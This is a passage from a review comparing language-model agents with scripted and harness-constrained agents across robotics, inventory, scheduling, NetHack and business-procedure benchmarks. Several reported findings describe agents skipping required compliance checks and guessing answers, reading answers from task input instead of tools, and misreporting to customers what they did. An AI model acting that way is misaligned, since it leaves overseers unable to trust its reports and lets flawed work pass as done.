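The headline result of the next robotics experiment also favoured structure, but for a very different reason. Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, compared a scripted planner with Llama-3, a language model from 2024, running on a local computer. A simulated robot arm had to pick up a red block and put it down in a marked zone. Each planner attempted the task 75 times, and each attempt was paired with one by the other planner that had the same starting positions, random seed and faults.

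| Condition | Pairs | Scripted planner succeeded | Language model succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Delayed sensor reading | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Slipping grip | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Targets pushed out of reach | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Delay and slipping together | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Corrupted plan | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 75 | 48 | 33 |

The scripted planner succeeded in 64% of attempts and the language model in 44%, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. But all 15 of the language model's extra failures came from corrupted plans, a fault that could not affect the scripted planner. The language model writes its plan as text in JSON format. The fault deletes required entries from this text or breaks its syntax, and a checker then rejects it. The scripted planner passes its plan to the robot's controller as objects in the computer's memory, so it produces no text for the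 fault to corrupt.

Joy acknowledges this and attributes the result to a weakness in the text interface, not in the model's reasoning. Avoiding such an interface is an advantage of the scripted design. But the planner's 15 successes out of 15 are not evidence that it can withstand faults, because the fault never reached it.

The harness also made the fault as damaging as possible, because it ended the attempt whenever a plan was rejected. At the lowest setting, Joy's formula gives a 46% chance of corruption, so a harness that could request a new plan twice would receive at least one intact plan about 90% of the time (1 − 0.464³). At the highest setting the formula gives 100%, so new requests wouldn't help. But the formula doesn't fit the results very well. All five attempts at the lowest setting failed, which would happen only about 2% of the time with a 46% chance of corruption. The fault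 may have occurred more often than intended, or the checker may have rejected some plans for other reasons.

At least these failures were safe. The checker replaced each bad plan with an empty one, and the arm did not move.

The other 60 pairs were almost certain to tie, so they don't show that the two planners are equally robust. In 25 pairs, the task was so easy that both planners always succeeded. The sensor delay, for example, misplaced the block by 2.5 cm, which the gripper could tolerate. In another 15, the fault pushed every target out of reach and both always failed. In the remaining 20, success depended on whether the block slipped, which the shared random seed determined. Each planner made a single plan at the start, so neither could pick up a block it had dropped. The ties show that Llama-3 could write a valid plan for this task, but they show almost nothing about how either planner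 responds when something goes wrong, because neither could change its plan.

Success counts also leave out how far the block ended up from the zone. When the targets were moved a medium distance, it ended up 32 cm away with the language model and 22 cm away with the scripted planner. At the largest distance, the language model came slightly closer (27 cm against 28 cm).

The comparison excluded 99 attempts that Joy made with OpenAI models in earlier pilot runs. All of them failed before the simulation began, mostly because of connection errors or an exhausted usage quota. Excluding them was reasonable because they didn't test planning, but such failures can stop a robot that depends on a remote model, a risk that a local planner avoids. An average attempt took 15.8 seconds with the local language model and 0.15 seconds with the script.

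A test of BDI robots did let the decision-maker respond to a failure. Researchers connected Jason, the BDI language, to the Robot Operating System, a common toolkit for controlling robots, and wrote a Python program that did the same job. The robots bid for tasks in an auction. The researchers then made one robot's navigation agent fail. The BDI system detected the failure, cancelled the affected tasks and reassigned the goals to the remaining robots.

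This is the kind of recovery that advocates of BDI agents have in mind, and a failed robot is a more realistic problem than a garbled file. But the experiment compared BDI with ordinary code, and both are ways of writing explicit rules. A Python programmer who anticipates the failure can write the same recovery. BDI languages may make this easier for the programmer, because trying another way to reach a goal is built into them, but that does not show that the finished robots would outlast ones controlled by a language model.

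### Noticing a problem and paying too much to fix it

Robots often fail for physical reasons that no decision-maker could prevent. In business simulations, decisions have more influence on the result. STOCKTAKE, the 26-week stock-control test, puts each agent on a scale between two programs. The lower one is a textbook rule that ignores all news about ports, suppliers and canals. Every week it orders enough to bring its stock, including goods already on the way, up to a fixed level:

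S = μL + zσ√L

Here μ is average weekly demand (20 units), σ is its usual variation (4 units), L is the number of weeks to cover (4), and z reflects how much worse it is to run out than to hold too much (about 1.67). This gives a level of about 93 units. The upper program is the Bayesian one described earlier. Each week it samples about 200 possible futures from its probability estimates, tries a short menu of actions against them and takes the cheapest. An agent's skill score is

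skill = (C_base − C_agent) / (C_base − C_ref)

where C_base, C_agent and C_ref are the total costs of the textbook rule, the agent and the Bayesian program. In one scenario, the rule spent $9,101, the Bayesian program $6,932 on average and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. The model's score was therefore 562 / 2,169, or 0.26. A score below zero means that the company would have saved money by using the rule.

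Deb and Krishnan ran four models once on each of 50 scenarios and had another model check whether the four models' weekly explanations named the hidden problems.

| Model | Average skill | Scenarios in which it beat the textbook rule | Hidden problems it named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.62 | 42 of 50 | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.49 | 40 of 50 | 88% |
| Grok 4.5 | −0.13 | 21 of 50 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −0.23 | 28 of 50 | 84% |

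All four decision-makers noticed nearly the same share of problems, usually in the week they began, but they responded very differently. In a scenario with a two-week canal closure, DeepSeek-V4-Pro diagnosed the closure correctly, then fixed its freight price for four weeks, paid for air freight and ordered 80 units. It already had 117 units on the way, and customers were buying about 20 a week. The resulting costs continued after the closure ended, and the model scored −1.45.

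Claude Sonnet 5 made the opposite mistake in the scenario where it scored 0.26. It identified the port congestion and stopped ordering by sea. Later, with no stock left, it treated the 104 units in transit as enough, although they were stuck in that same congestion. The shelves stayed empty for four weeks, at a cost of $660 to $823 a week. The Bayesian program kept placing modest orders, which arrived as the port cleared.

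Deb and Krishnan argue that the models' main weakness is acting on their knowledge. The traces support this, but the experiment can't fully separate knowledge from action. A model got credit for noticing a problem just by naming it, but a good order also depends on how long the problem will last. The Bayesian program had a figure for this, an 85% chance each week that a congested port stays congested, for up to eight weeks. The models did not, so a model could name the congestion correctly and still misjudge its duration, which would be a gap in knowledge.

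The textbook rule reads no news, yet it did surprisingly well, beating two of the models on average because it can't overreact to false alarms. Its robustness is limited, because it also can't respond when responding would help. GPT-5.4 beat it in 42 of 50 scenarios, so a good model can gain more from reading the news than it loses by reacting badly.

### Twenty-four rules for running a factory

STOCKTAKE's designers chose one sensible rule. *DynaSchedBench* (Cao, Yuan and Liu, 2026) shows how much depends on that choice. In its simulated factories, new jobs arrive while machines break down and processing times vary. At each step, the decision-maker picks which job goes to which machine. Factories often use dispatching rules for this, such as "take the job that arrived first". The researchers combined eight rules for choosing a job with three for choosing a machine, then tested the resulting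 24 fixed rules and ten language models on 70 factories. They measured how much longer each schedule took than the best one found for the same factory.

| Decision-maker | Average extra time |
|---|---|
| Best of ten language models (Qwen3-8B) | 1.01% |
| Best of 24 rules | 1.11% |
| Worst of ten language models (GPT-5 Mini) | 1.93% |
| Median rule | 1.94% |
| Worst rule | 51.52% |

The best model and the best rule scored too closely to show which is better. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.53 points in the model's favour to 0.39 points in the rule's. Both scores also benefit from hindsight, because the researchers chose the best model and the best rule using the same factories that produced those scores.

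The worst rule takes the quickest job first and gives it to the machine that can do it fastest. This probably sends too much work to the fast machines, where it has to wait. None of the models made a mistake that large. A language model can therefore protect a factory whose managers would otherwise choose a bad rule. A manager with records of past orders can get the same protection by testing all 24 rules on those orders, and the winning rule then costs almost nothing to run.

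The test environment helped the models by offering only valid actions, so they could not assign a job to a broken machine. Most of the models were small or cheap, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, so the results may understate what the largest models can do.

Giving the model more information did not reliably improve the schedules. With a summary of the factory's statistics, schedules took on average 0.65% longer than the best known. When Cao and colleagues added details of the factory's structure, the average rose to 1.66%. They call this an "observability paradox", but the second average has a standard error of about one percentage point, as large as the difference between the two. The medians were 0.25% and 0.35%, so a few bad schedules probably account for most of the gap. Giving the model simulation tools more than tripled the amount of text it processed without improving the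 schedules.

### NetHack, from hand-written bots to coded skills

NetHack, a computer game from 1987, offers vastly more choices than the few available in factory scheduling. The player must find an amulet in a dungeon of more than 50 levels, generated anew for each game, and carry it back to the surface. A winning game can take over 100,000 moves, and a player who dies must start over.

Advocates of structure sometimes cite a NetHack contest from 2021. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022), in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, report that symbolic bots took the top three places. The best bot's median score was nearly three times that of the best neural entry, which also relied heavily on hand-written rules. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, report a more than fourfold gap between the two approaches. The neural networks they trained on recordings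 of the winning bot beat earlier networks, but making the networks larger was not enough to match the bot.

The winner, AutoAscend, was a behaviour tree whose strategies could interrupt one another. The bot switched from exploring to fighting when a monster appeared, and to emergency healing when its health fell too low. In a fight, it used a formula to score 34 possible actions and took the highest-scoring one. It ate safe, fresh corpses first, then carried food when hungry, and it prayed when fainting unless it had prayed in the last 500 turns. According to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024), the bot stayed on the first dungeon level until its character was strong enough to go deeper.

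AutoAscend still came nowhere near winning. Its median score was 5,300, while human players who win average about 7 million. Its results also depended heavily on the character it had to play. It scored over 30,000 in one in 20 of its games as a Valkyrie, a strong fighter, but did much worse as weaker characters such as tourists and healers.

The losing side in the contest included no modern language-model agents, though people often misread the result as if it did. Most neural entries learned by trial and error from the game's score. They had no good way to use written advice, such as the game's large fan-made encyclopedia, while programmers could build that advice into a bot. A current language model has probably been trained on much of it.

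In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) ask how many of the decisions a language model should make. They wrote 78 skills in Python, such as exploring a level, fighting at close range or picking up armour. In one condition, the model chose every basic command, such as a step to the east. In another, it could choose only skills, which the code carried out. The code returned control to the model when the character lost health or a new monster appeared. In a third condition, the model could choose either basic commands or skills.

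Over 32 games per condition, GPT-5 reached an average progression of 4.64% with skills and 1.78% with basic commands. Progression is an estimate, based on records of human games, of how often players who get that far go on to win, not of how much of the game the agent has completed. GPT-5 reached the fourth dungeon level in 84% of games with skills and 3% without. With skills, one call to the model could cover many moves, so the average game cost $6.44 instead of $50.41.

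The same model did much better when code made the small decisions, but not all of the gain comes from handing over control. Cupiał and colleagues built the skills from human knowledge of NetHack and improved them partly by watching GPT-5 play. The agent with basic commands had the same map memory but none of the tactics in the skills. A fairer comparison would also give that agent the tactics in words.

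The skills did not cover every situation, and a language model's flexibility was useful when they didn't. In one game, a guard trapped GPT-5 in a vault and demanded that it drop its gold. No skill could do that, so an agent restricted to the library could not have obeyed. After several pointless calls, GPT-5 used basic commands to drop 650 gold pieces and walk out, then returned to exploring with a skill.

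Cupiał and colleagues tested such gaps more systematically. They removed one family of skills at a time and had another model, Gemma-4-31B, play 64 games in each condition. Removing the exploration skills, which include taking the stairs, severely limited the agent that could use only skills. The agent that could also use basic commands generally lost less performance, but it did not always recover.

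Across 14 models, that freedom more than doubled the cost per game, from $0.59 to $1.36, while average progression was 1.98% with skills alone and 1.88% with both. Some weaker models did worse when given the larger choice. Gemma3-12B's progression fell from 0.89% with skills alone to 0.13% with both. The extra freedom is valuable if the skill library leaves gaps in the domain and a burden otherwise, so the better design depends on the library's coverage.

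People wrote the skills in that experiment, but a language model can also write its own. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) let agents play ten NetHack games, review them, and revise a permanent collection of notes, strategies and Python tools before playing ten new ones. They repeated this 40 times without retraining the models. Claude Opus 5.5's average score rose from about 2,000 to about 6,000. The other five models showed no reliable improvement, and GPT-5.6 Sol's average fell from about 570 to 420.

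A score of 6,000 is not comparable to AutoAscend's 5,300, because the first is an average, which a few very good games can raise, and the second is a median. The contest also required entrants to play a variety of characters. GPT-5's average score of 1,279 with coded skills is no easier to compare, because GPT-5 always played a Valkyrie and had at most 5,000 moves.

The result weakens the objection that structure takes too much human work, at least for the strongest of these models. It also shows a new risk, which is that an agent can introduce errors into the structure it writes. When Singh and colleagues ran the same experiment on the board game Go, Claude Opus 5 improved substantially until the last round, when it made an error in one of its own tools and its results dropped sharply. An agent that writes its own rules needs a way to test them before relying on them.

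### Where the experiments meet and what they leave out

These experiments disagree about which decision-maker does better, but they point to the same weakness in language-model agents, which sometimes fail to act on relevant information in their context. Claude Opus 4.6 fetched a procedure and ignored it, and Claude Sonnet 5 diagnosed a blocked port and then counted on the goods stuck behind it. Code that applies the knowledge directly prevents this failure for the decisions it covers, which is probably part of why GPT-5 did so much better with coded skills.

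In these experiments, how well a structured agent performed also depended on what people put into it. OntoAgent's script contained the right movement command, and the language models nearly always chose that command too once they could read about it. Two equally simple dispatching rules produced schedules 1% and 52% longer than the best schedule.

None of these studies tests the sceptics' main claim, that a structured agent fails when it meets something its designers did not foresee. OntoAgent had a script for everything Daniel asked. Joy's scripted planner had one simple task, the Bayesian program had the exact probability of every possible event, and a dispatching rule gives an answer in every situation. The NetHack experiment that removed skills comes closest, but a language model was in charge in every condition, so it shows only how a hybrid, rather than a purely structured agent, handles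 missing skills.

HARMONIC's interchangeable design would make the missing experiment fairly easy to run. Outsiders could write a few dozen repair scenarios, some that fit OntoAgent's scripts and others that include surprises, such as a mislabelled part or a mechanic who changes his mind halfway through. OntoAgent, a current language model in a plain loop, and the same model behind a few coded checks would each attempt every scenario, and judges would count completed repairs, safe halts and harmful actions.

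## Experiments that add fixed structure to a language-model agent

Some experiments add a constraint around the language model rather than replacing the whole decision-maker. These constraints usually make agents follow a procedure more often. They have less effect on the number of correct answers and sometimes lower it, because blocking a shortcut doesn't give the model the judgement it needs to do the task well.

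### Five common constraints

An airline could run its cancellation agent inside a finite-state machine with four states: look up the booking, check eligibility, act, and tell the customer. The model writes the text in each state, but code controls which state can come next, so the model can't go straight from the lookup to the cancellation. *MarkovSim* (2026), a harness for engineering simulations, uses a similar structure. Its agent generates one modelling step and then moves to a verification state. If the step passes, the agent starts the next one. If the agent needs help, it enters a state that waits for the engineer's reply. If the agent itself fails, it enters a paused state from which it can recover.

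Inside a state, the model could still call the wrong tool, so many designers permit only one tool per state and force the model to call it. In the lookup state, the model then supplies only the booking number.

Output checks test the model's output, for example whether a booking date is a real date. When a check fails, the harness prompts the model again, up to a fixed limit, and then halts or calls a person. These bounded retries remove only the errors that the check can detect. For example, a model might extract the booking date correctly 90% of the time, write an impossible date 8% of the time, and write a plausible but wrong date 2% of the time. If errors are independent across attempts and the harness allows three attempts, correct answers rise to 97.8% and halts fall to 0.05%, but undetected errors rise to 2.2%.

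The fifth constraint is a symbolic rule that can veto an action. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) writes such rules in temporal logic, which can express the order of events. The rule G(search → F cite) means that a search is always (G) followed eventually (F) by a citation. A harness can't block violations of this rule, because the agent might still add the citation until the run ends. The harness can enforce "never cancel before checking eligibility", because the agent breaks that rule at the moment it proposes the cancellation.

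Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 types of procedure, which needed between 2 and 50 tool calls. One harness blocked a forbidden call and warned the model, but let the call through if the model repeated it unchanged. This improved compliance in five of the seven models, most of all in the weakest, and raised accuracy by about two points on average, though two strong models did slightly worse. It helped because models rarely repeated a blocked call unchanged. A stricter harness ended the run after three violations of the same rule. For four of the seven models this was the worst option, worse even than no enforcement, because a stopped agent can't correct itself. The tools only did arithmetic, so the test doesn't show how useful it is to stop an agent when its next violation could hurt someone.

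### Releasing a procedure one step at a time

Companies write standard operating procedures for routine work such as classifying dangerous goods or checking new business customers. An agent usually gets the whole procedure in its prompt. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) compared this with a server that releases each step only after the agent has reported on the previous one. The procedure text was the same in both conditions. Schabert, who works at Amazon Web Services, and Peters ran 15,475 trials with four open-weight models on 13 sets of tasks from SOP-Bench, a benchmark of business procedures with simulated tools.

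The table covers the 12 sets of tasks for which adherence could be measured. Adherence is the share of trials in which the agent called at least half of the expected tools. Raw accuracy counts every correct answer, while grounded accuracy counts only correct answers from trials that met this threshold.

| Model | Adherence, whole procedure → stepwise | Grounded accuracy | Change in raw accuracy |
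|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 points (could be chance) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 points |

Ministral, by far the smallest model, gained 6.5 points of grounded accuracy. But its raw accuracy rose only 2.3 points, so most of the gain came from questions it had previously answered correctly without following the procedure. The three larger models could already work out the procedure from the prompt. They lost some raw accuracy because the server removed shortcuts that had often led to the right answer.

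The effect is clearest in the 90 tasks about checking business customers:

| Model | Correct with whole procedure (skipping most checks) | Correct stepwise (skipping most checks) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 50 (22) | 39 (3) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73 (36) | 35 (0) |
| GLM 5 | 65 (20) | 50 (0) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71 (34) | 54 (0) |

Stepwise delivery lowered raw accuracy for all four agents, but raw accuracy also counts correct guesses. DeepSeek's correct answers fell from 73 to 35, while the number based on the checks hardly changed (37 and 35). Kimi's correct answers based on the checks rose from 37 to 54. A bank runs these checks to catch customers whose paperwork looks fine, and an agent that guesses from the paperwork will miss them.

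Shortcuts of this kind made up only 2.4% to 6.8% of all correct answers when the models had the whole procedure. *Beyond Task Completion* reports that 27% to 78% of the successes recorded on τ-bench were corrupt, depending on the model, but it counts many more kinds of violation, including mismatches between what an agent observed, what it told the customer and what it did. Schabert and Peters would count a run as adherent if the agent called every required tool but misreported the results.

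Their adherence standard requires only half of the expected tools and ignores the order of the calls and the values the agent sends. When they required every expected tool, stepwise delivery lowered adherence for two models, from 87% to 84% for GLM and from 89% to 83% for Kimi. They don't regard the stricter test as reliable, because SOP-Bench doesn't list the tools each task needs, and every substitute list they tried favoured one condition or the other. Ministral's adherence improved with stepwise delivery under every definition, but the evidence that the larger models followed procedures more completely is weak.

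Results also varied widely by procedure. Averaged over the four models, grounded accuracy rose by 39.8 points in detecting faked web traffic and by 13.3 points in patient intake, where models had often ignored the procedure. It fell by 21.6 points in video classification and by 14.0 points in one of the two referral-fraud procedures. Both of these procedures contain decision trees, and an agent that sees one step at a time can't look ahead to see which branch matters. This is a limit of a server that releases steps in a fixed order. A state machine that chose the next step from the last tool result might avoid it, but the study didn't test one.

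Mistakes in a procedure also do more harm when an agent follows it faithfully. In a pilot, the customer-service procedure checked whether to escalate a case before checking whether it was already resolved, and the agent scored 14 points lower when given the procedure step by step than when given all of it in the prompt. The step records showed which steps were faulty, and a second agent reordered them within a minute, which cut the gap to 4 points. In a warehouse procedure, the simulated barcode scanner contradicted the answer key in 41% of cases. DeepSeek scored 45% when it followed the steps and used the scanner's results. With the whole procedure in its prompt, it scored 57% by ignoring the scanner and reading the barcode result from the task's input data. Schabert and Peters excluded this procedure from their main results.

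Two features of the design make the cause of the gains uncertain. Stepwise delivery gave the models shorter instructions, stopped them from skipping ahead and added some advice at each step, such as to treat an empty tool result as a success. A condition that showed one step at a time but let the model request any other step would help separate these effects. Schabert and Peters also corrected the procedures using only records from stepwise runs, on the same tasks as the final test, which may have favoured stepwise delivery.

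The extra control made each run 2.1 to 2.9 times as expensive, mainly because the harness sent the growing conversation again at every step. A stepwise run with Ministral still cost about 1 cent, compared with 4.4 cents for Kimi. The small model in a strict harness could be a reasonable choice for a company that needs a record of every check, if 67.5% accuracy is enough.

### Repeatable runs and correct runs

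Auditors often want an agent to do the same thing every time. Dhage (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, tested whether a harness can achieve this. Two open-weight models each performed two artificial tasks, estimating losses on 12 loans and classifying ten contract clauses. The first harness combined a four-state machine, one permitted tool per state, output checks and bounded retries. Dhage ran each combination 100 times and measured the share of runs whose full record exactly matched the most common record:

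| Task and model | No harness | First harness | Harness with checked plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Contracts, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Loans, Gemma-3-27B | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Contracts, Gemma-3-27B | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

The first harness improved reproducibility in one case and worsened it in two, and the difference in the fourth was small enough to be chance. Dhage examined the records and found that the tools, states and final answers hardly varied among successful runs, with or without the harness, but that the plan each model wrote in its own words before starting did. If one run's plan contained "load_document" and another's "Load Document", the measure counted them as different, although the agent then did exactly the same work. The two declines are therefore weak evidence that structure can make agents erratic.

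Dhage then required the plan to be a list of states and tools in a fixed format, and the harness checked it before any tool could run. The abstract reports perfect reproducibility in all four cases, but the results table shows 0.98 for Qwen on the loan task, where the model twice failed to call a tool. Much of the improvement was inevitable because the harness now recorded the approved plan in a standard form instead of the model's own text, and a four-state sequence allows only one valid plan. Any two completed runs therefore had matching plans.

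The experiment is a weak test of harnesses because the agents already got 97% to 100% of runs right without the checked plan, which left little to improve. Compared with no harness, the final version used 15% to 17% fewer tokens. It made Qwen 14% to 25% faster but Gemma 41% to 47% slower. Dhage did not count retries but suspects that Gemma was slower because it had to rewrite its plan more often.

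Some developers try to make the model itself repeatable instead. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, studied agents that operate a desktop computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks in OSWorld at least once in ten attempts, but solved only about 36% in all ten. To find out whether random sampling causes this gap, they gave three small models deterministic decoding. They set the temperature to zero and used software whose arithmetic doesn't depend on how many requests share a batch. In a third condition, the agent also reused one written plan in every run. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent solved three times out of three:

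| Model | Normal sampling | Deterministic decoding | Deterministic decoding and fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.9% |
| OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% | 18.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 15.2% | 20.5% | 16.9% |

Deterministic decoding helped two models and hurt the third, and results still varied between runs. Qwen succeeded in 29.3% of attempts but solved only 16.6% of tasks every time. The computer it was operating is one likely source of that variation. In a separate test, cosmetic changes to the screen lowered the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three attempts from 61.2% to 55.7%.

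Clearer instructions helped more. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to make the success criteria explicit, the three-out-of-three rate rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5, from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude and from 35.7% to 38.2% for Kimi 2.5. They took the criteria from the scripts that mark the test, so the gains show how much of the failure came from agents not knowing those criteria. A real user could supply the same information by answering questions. GPT-5 reached 63.2% with up to five retries and targeted feedback from a simulated user, compared with 55.7% when it had the same number of retries but was told only that it had failed. Some apparent unreliability therefore comes from incomplete requests, and a fixed plan or deterministic decoding can't supply the missing information.

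### A simulated shop under biased instructions

Chimera is a hybrid agent designed to withstand bad instructions. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Akarlar, 2025), the 2024 model GPT-4o set prices and advertising for a simulated online shop for 52 weeks. The instructions pushed it to sell as much as possible in one scenario and to charge as much as possible in another. A second agent added a symbolic rule checker called the Guardian, which replaces a forbidden action with a nearby permitted one, such as reducing a proposed 60% price rise to 50%. The full Chimera also had a causal model that predicted how each proposal would affect profit and customers' trust in the brand.

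| Instructions | GPT-4o alone | With rule checker | Chimera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | $1.34 million | $1.69 million | $1.89 million |
| Sell more | −$0.10 million | $0.66 million | $1.52 million |
| Charge more | $1.62 million | $1.69 million | $1.96 million |

The rule checker produced the more convincing result. When told to sell more, GPT-4o without the checker proposed prices below cost in 43 of 52 weeks. The checker blocked such prices, turning a loss into a profit. But it could only raise a bad price to the lowest permitted one, so the shop made very little profit per sale. None of its rules covered trust, which still fell by 10% when the model was told to charge more. Akarlar also used a model checker, which found no rule violation in about 174 million states. That check covered four possible price changes and six advertising budgets, and it tested only whether the written rules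 were followed, not whether following them makes money.

Chimera's further advantage depends on its causal model, which was trained on 25,000 simulated episodes before the test and retrained on new results every ten weeks. Even at one week each, those episodes would amount to about 480 years of trading, far more than a real shop would have to learn from. They also simulated the same kind of trading that Chimera then faced in the test. GPT-4o on its own had no such data. Akarlar acknowledges that the predictions may get worse if the market differs from the training data, but did not test this. A fairer experiment would give every agent a summary of the same data, then change how customers respond to prices after training.

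The agents also had different instructions. GPT-4o on its own had to maximise profit through either volume or high prices. Chimera had to maximise long-term profit and trust, and received the company's preference for volume or high prices only as background. Its resistance to the bias may therefore come partly from a better objective. In the balanced scenario, which avoids this problem, the rule checker added $0.35 million and the causal model a further $0.20 million. However, each result comes from one simulated year with one random seed, even though the model ran at a high temperature. Some figures also conflict. When GPT-4o was told to charge more, final trust in its shop is 0.36 in the text and 0.47 in the summary table.

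### Programs that a model writes in advance

In all these designs, the language model still takes part in each run. It can instead write the fixed structure beforehand and do less, or nothing, while the agent operates. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) started from a chess contest in which 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses came from illegal moves. It had the model write a program that checks whether a move is legal, try it out, and revise it when the game rejected a move. This took 14.5 rounds on average and 64 for chess. In new test games, the finished programs prevented every illegal move in all 145 text-based games. With this check, Gemini 2.5 Flash won 56% of its games against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38%. The method depends on a referee that reports every illegal move, and few businesses have an equivalent.

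For 16 single-player games, Lou and colleagues had the model write the whole player as a program. The programs averaged 0.870 points out of 1 without calling a model, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. GPT-5.2 did better on five games and the programs on three, with eight ties, so neither is clearly better. But playing the games with GPT-5.2 cost about $640 across two settings, while running the programs cost almost nothing.

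*LLM-Guided Heuristic Design from Simulation Traces* (Li and Li, 2026) had language models rewrite the scheduling rules for a simulated factory with faults. The rules assign products to production lines and control the vehicles that carry them. After each batch of simulations, a model read the event records of the worst run, proposed causes for the delays and edited the code. The rules stayed fixed during each run. In the best of five attempts with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the factory's score rose from 62.5 to 78.6 out of 100. The best conventional methods scored in the low 60s.

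Li and Li then introduced random breakdowns without letting the model revise anything. Each production line broke down every 80 to 120 minutes, and repairs took 20 to 60 minutes. The fixed rules still outperformed the conventional methods. This is evidence that written rules can keep working when conditions change, although a breakdown mostly makes existing problems worse and does not introduce a new kind of decision.

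A large part of the lead probably came from controlling when the vehicles charged their batteries, which the conventional methods couldn't do. The first problem the model identified was that vehicles ran flat and had to stop. A revision that added early charging and a preference for nearby jobs raised the score to 70.3, and this increase was almost half of the total gain. An engineer could have added a charging rule to the conventional methods as well.

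Game-playing programs show how such rules perform further from the conditions they were written for. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave coding agents a game's description and controls, an empty file and no time limit. The finished program had to play new games without calling a model. The strongest model tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, wrote StarCraft II programs that won 5, 12 and 16 of 16 games against the strategy game's hardest built-in opponent. The best of these won 59 of 60 games across all ten difficulty levels. Programs that Astra wrote against the weaker Elite opponent won at most one game in six at a harder level. In Civilization, three of its programs won all 48 games under the conditions they were written for and 74% of the finished games under seven other conditions. Most of their losses came when they faced a second opponent. The Elite and Civilization results are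 further examples of the domain coverage problem, with a language model as the designer.

Poor testing contributed to the failures. In 65 of 91 sessions with a smaller adventure game, the agent never tried its final program on a new starting position. One agent worked on Civilization for about 190 hours and delivered a program that lost all 16 test games. Huang and Xiao paused some sessions and continued each one twice, once with the old practice games and once with new ones. For Claude Fable 5, new practice games led to a better program in all nine completed pairs, by 12.4 points on average. Huang and Xiao found no reliable gain for two other models, one of which had almost no room to improve.

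A program is most useful when similar tasks recur. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior as Code*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a program for a task and reuse it on later tasks by changing the inputs. They compared this with an agent that used the same model at every step:

| Tasks | Model at every step | Reusable program |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics with changed names and numbers | 97.3% | 98.3% |
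| Telecom customer service, all four attempts correct | 47.4% | 71.9% |
| Airline customer service, all four attempts correct | 58.0% | 60.0% |
| One-off office tasks on a website | 84.9% | 62.4% |

On the mathematics problems, the agent reused an existing program 93% of the time and cost a seventh as much. On the one-off tasks there was nothing to reuse, and the programs often left the browser on the wrong page. The difference on the airline tasks is small enough to be due to chance.

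One control in this study helps separate the effect of knowledge from that of structure. When the step-by-step telecom agent also received transcripts of earlier runs, its single-attempt success rate rose from 60.3% to 67.1%. The program written from such transcripts reached 78.9%, so the same experience helped more in code than in the prompt.

Code also repeats its mistakes, so before storing a program, the system tests it on variations of the task and rejects it if the output doesn't change as it should. In an experiment with repeated database entries, the programs wrote about 63% of the records correctly with this test and none without it. One untested program ignored its input and would have treated every record alike.

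### From repeated investigations to fixed workflows

*Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a similar process at Microsoft's cloud-networking division, where a system handles tens of thousands of network incidents a month. When an incident is new, a language-model agent investigates it, and a person approves any change to the network. If the agent solves the problem, software extracts a template from the record of its tool calls. After at least ten successful runs, with the same sequence of actions in at least 90% of them, the template can become a hybrid workflow that calls a model only to interpret information. After at least 50 more successes and a human review, it can become ordinary code.

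After eight months, ordinary code handled about 45% of the work, hybrids about 30% and agents 25%. The cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled. Malik presents these figures as one company's records, not as a controlled comparison. Code also takes over the common, predictable incidents first, so a low failure rate for code wouldn't show that it handles the same incidents better than an agent.

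The promotion thresholds provide limited assurance, because by the rule of three, 50 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 6%. The later safeguards are therefore important. When a firmware update changed the format of a command's output, one workflow could no longer read it. The system returned that workflow to the hybrid stage, where a model could interpret the new format, and promoted it again after repeated successful runs. This worked because the failure was visible. If the update had swapped two columns of numbers, the code might have continued to run with the wrong values, and the system would have reacted only if a test or safety check caught the error.

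### Structured in operation, written by a model

Astra's StarCraft program is in practice a structured agent, but a language model chose its rules and decided when they were good enough. The two kinds of agent therefore differ partly in whether the model makes its decisions once in advance or again in every run.

That timing changes the pattern of errors. If an airline handles 10,000 cancellations a month, an agent that decides each case afresh and errs 1% of the time makes about 100 mistakes, scattered over all kinds of booking. A program that mishandles the 1% of bookings made on the night the clocks change also makes about 100 mistakes, but they all have the same cause, so one correction removes them all. Until someone finds the fault, though, running the program again gives the same wrong answer, while a second attempt by the agent might be right.

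Against the Elite opponent in StarCraft II, programs written by Claude Opus 4.8 won no games, those by Claude Fable 5 won 59% and those by GPT-6 Astra won 92%. These results complicate the argument that better language models will make structure unnecessary. Better models can improve structured agents as well as language-model agents, and they make it easier to rewrite a set of rules when the world changes.

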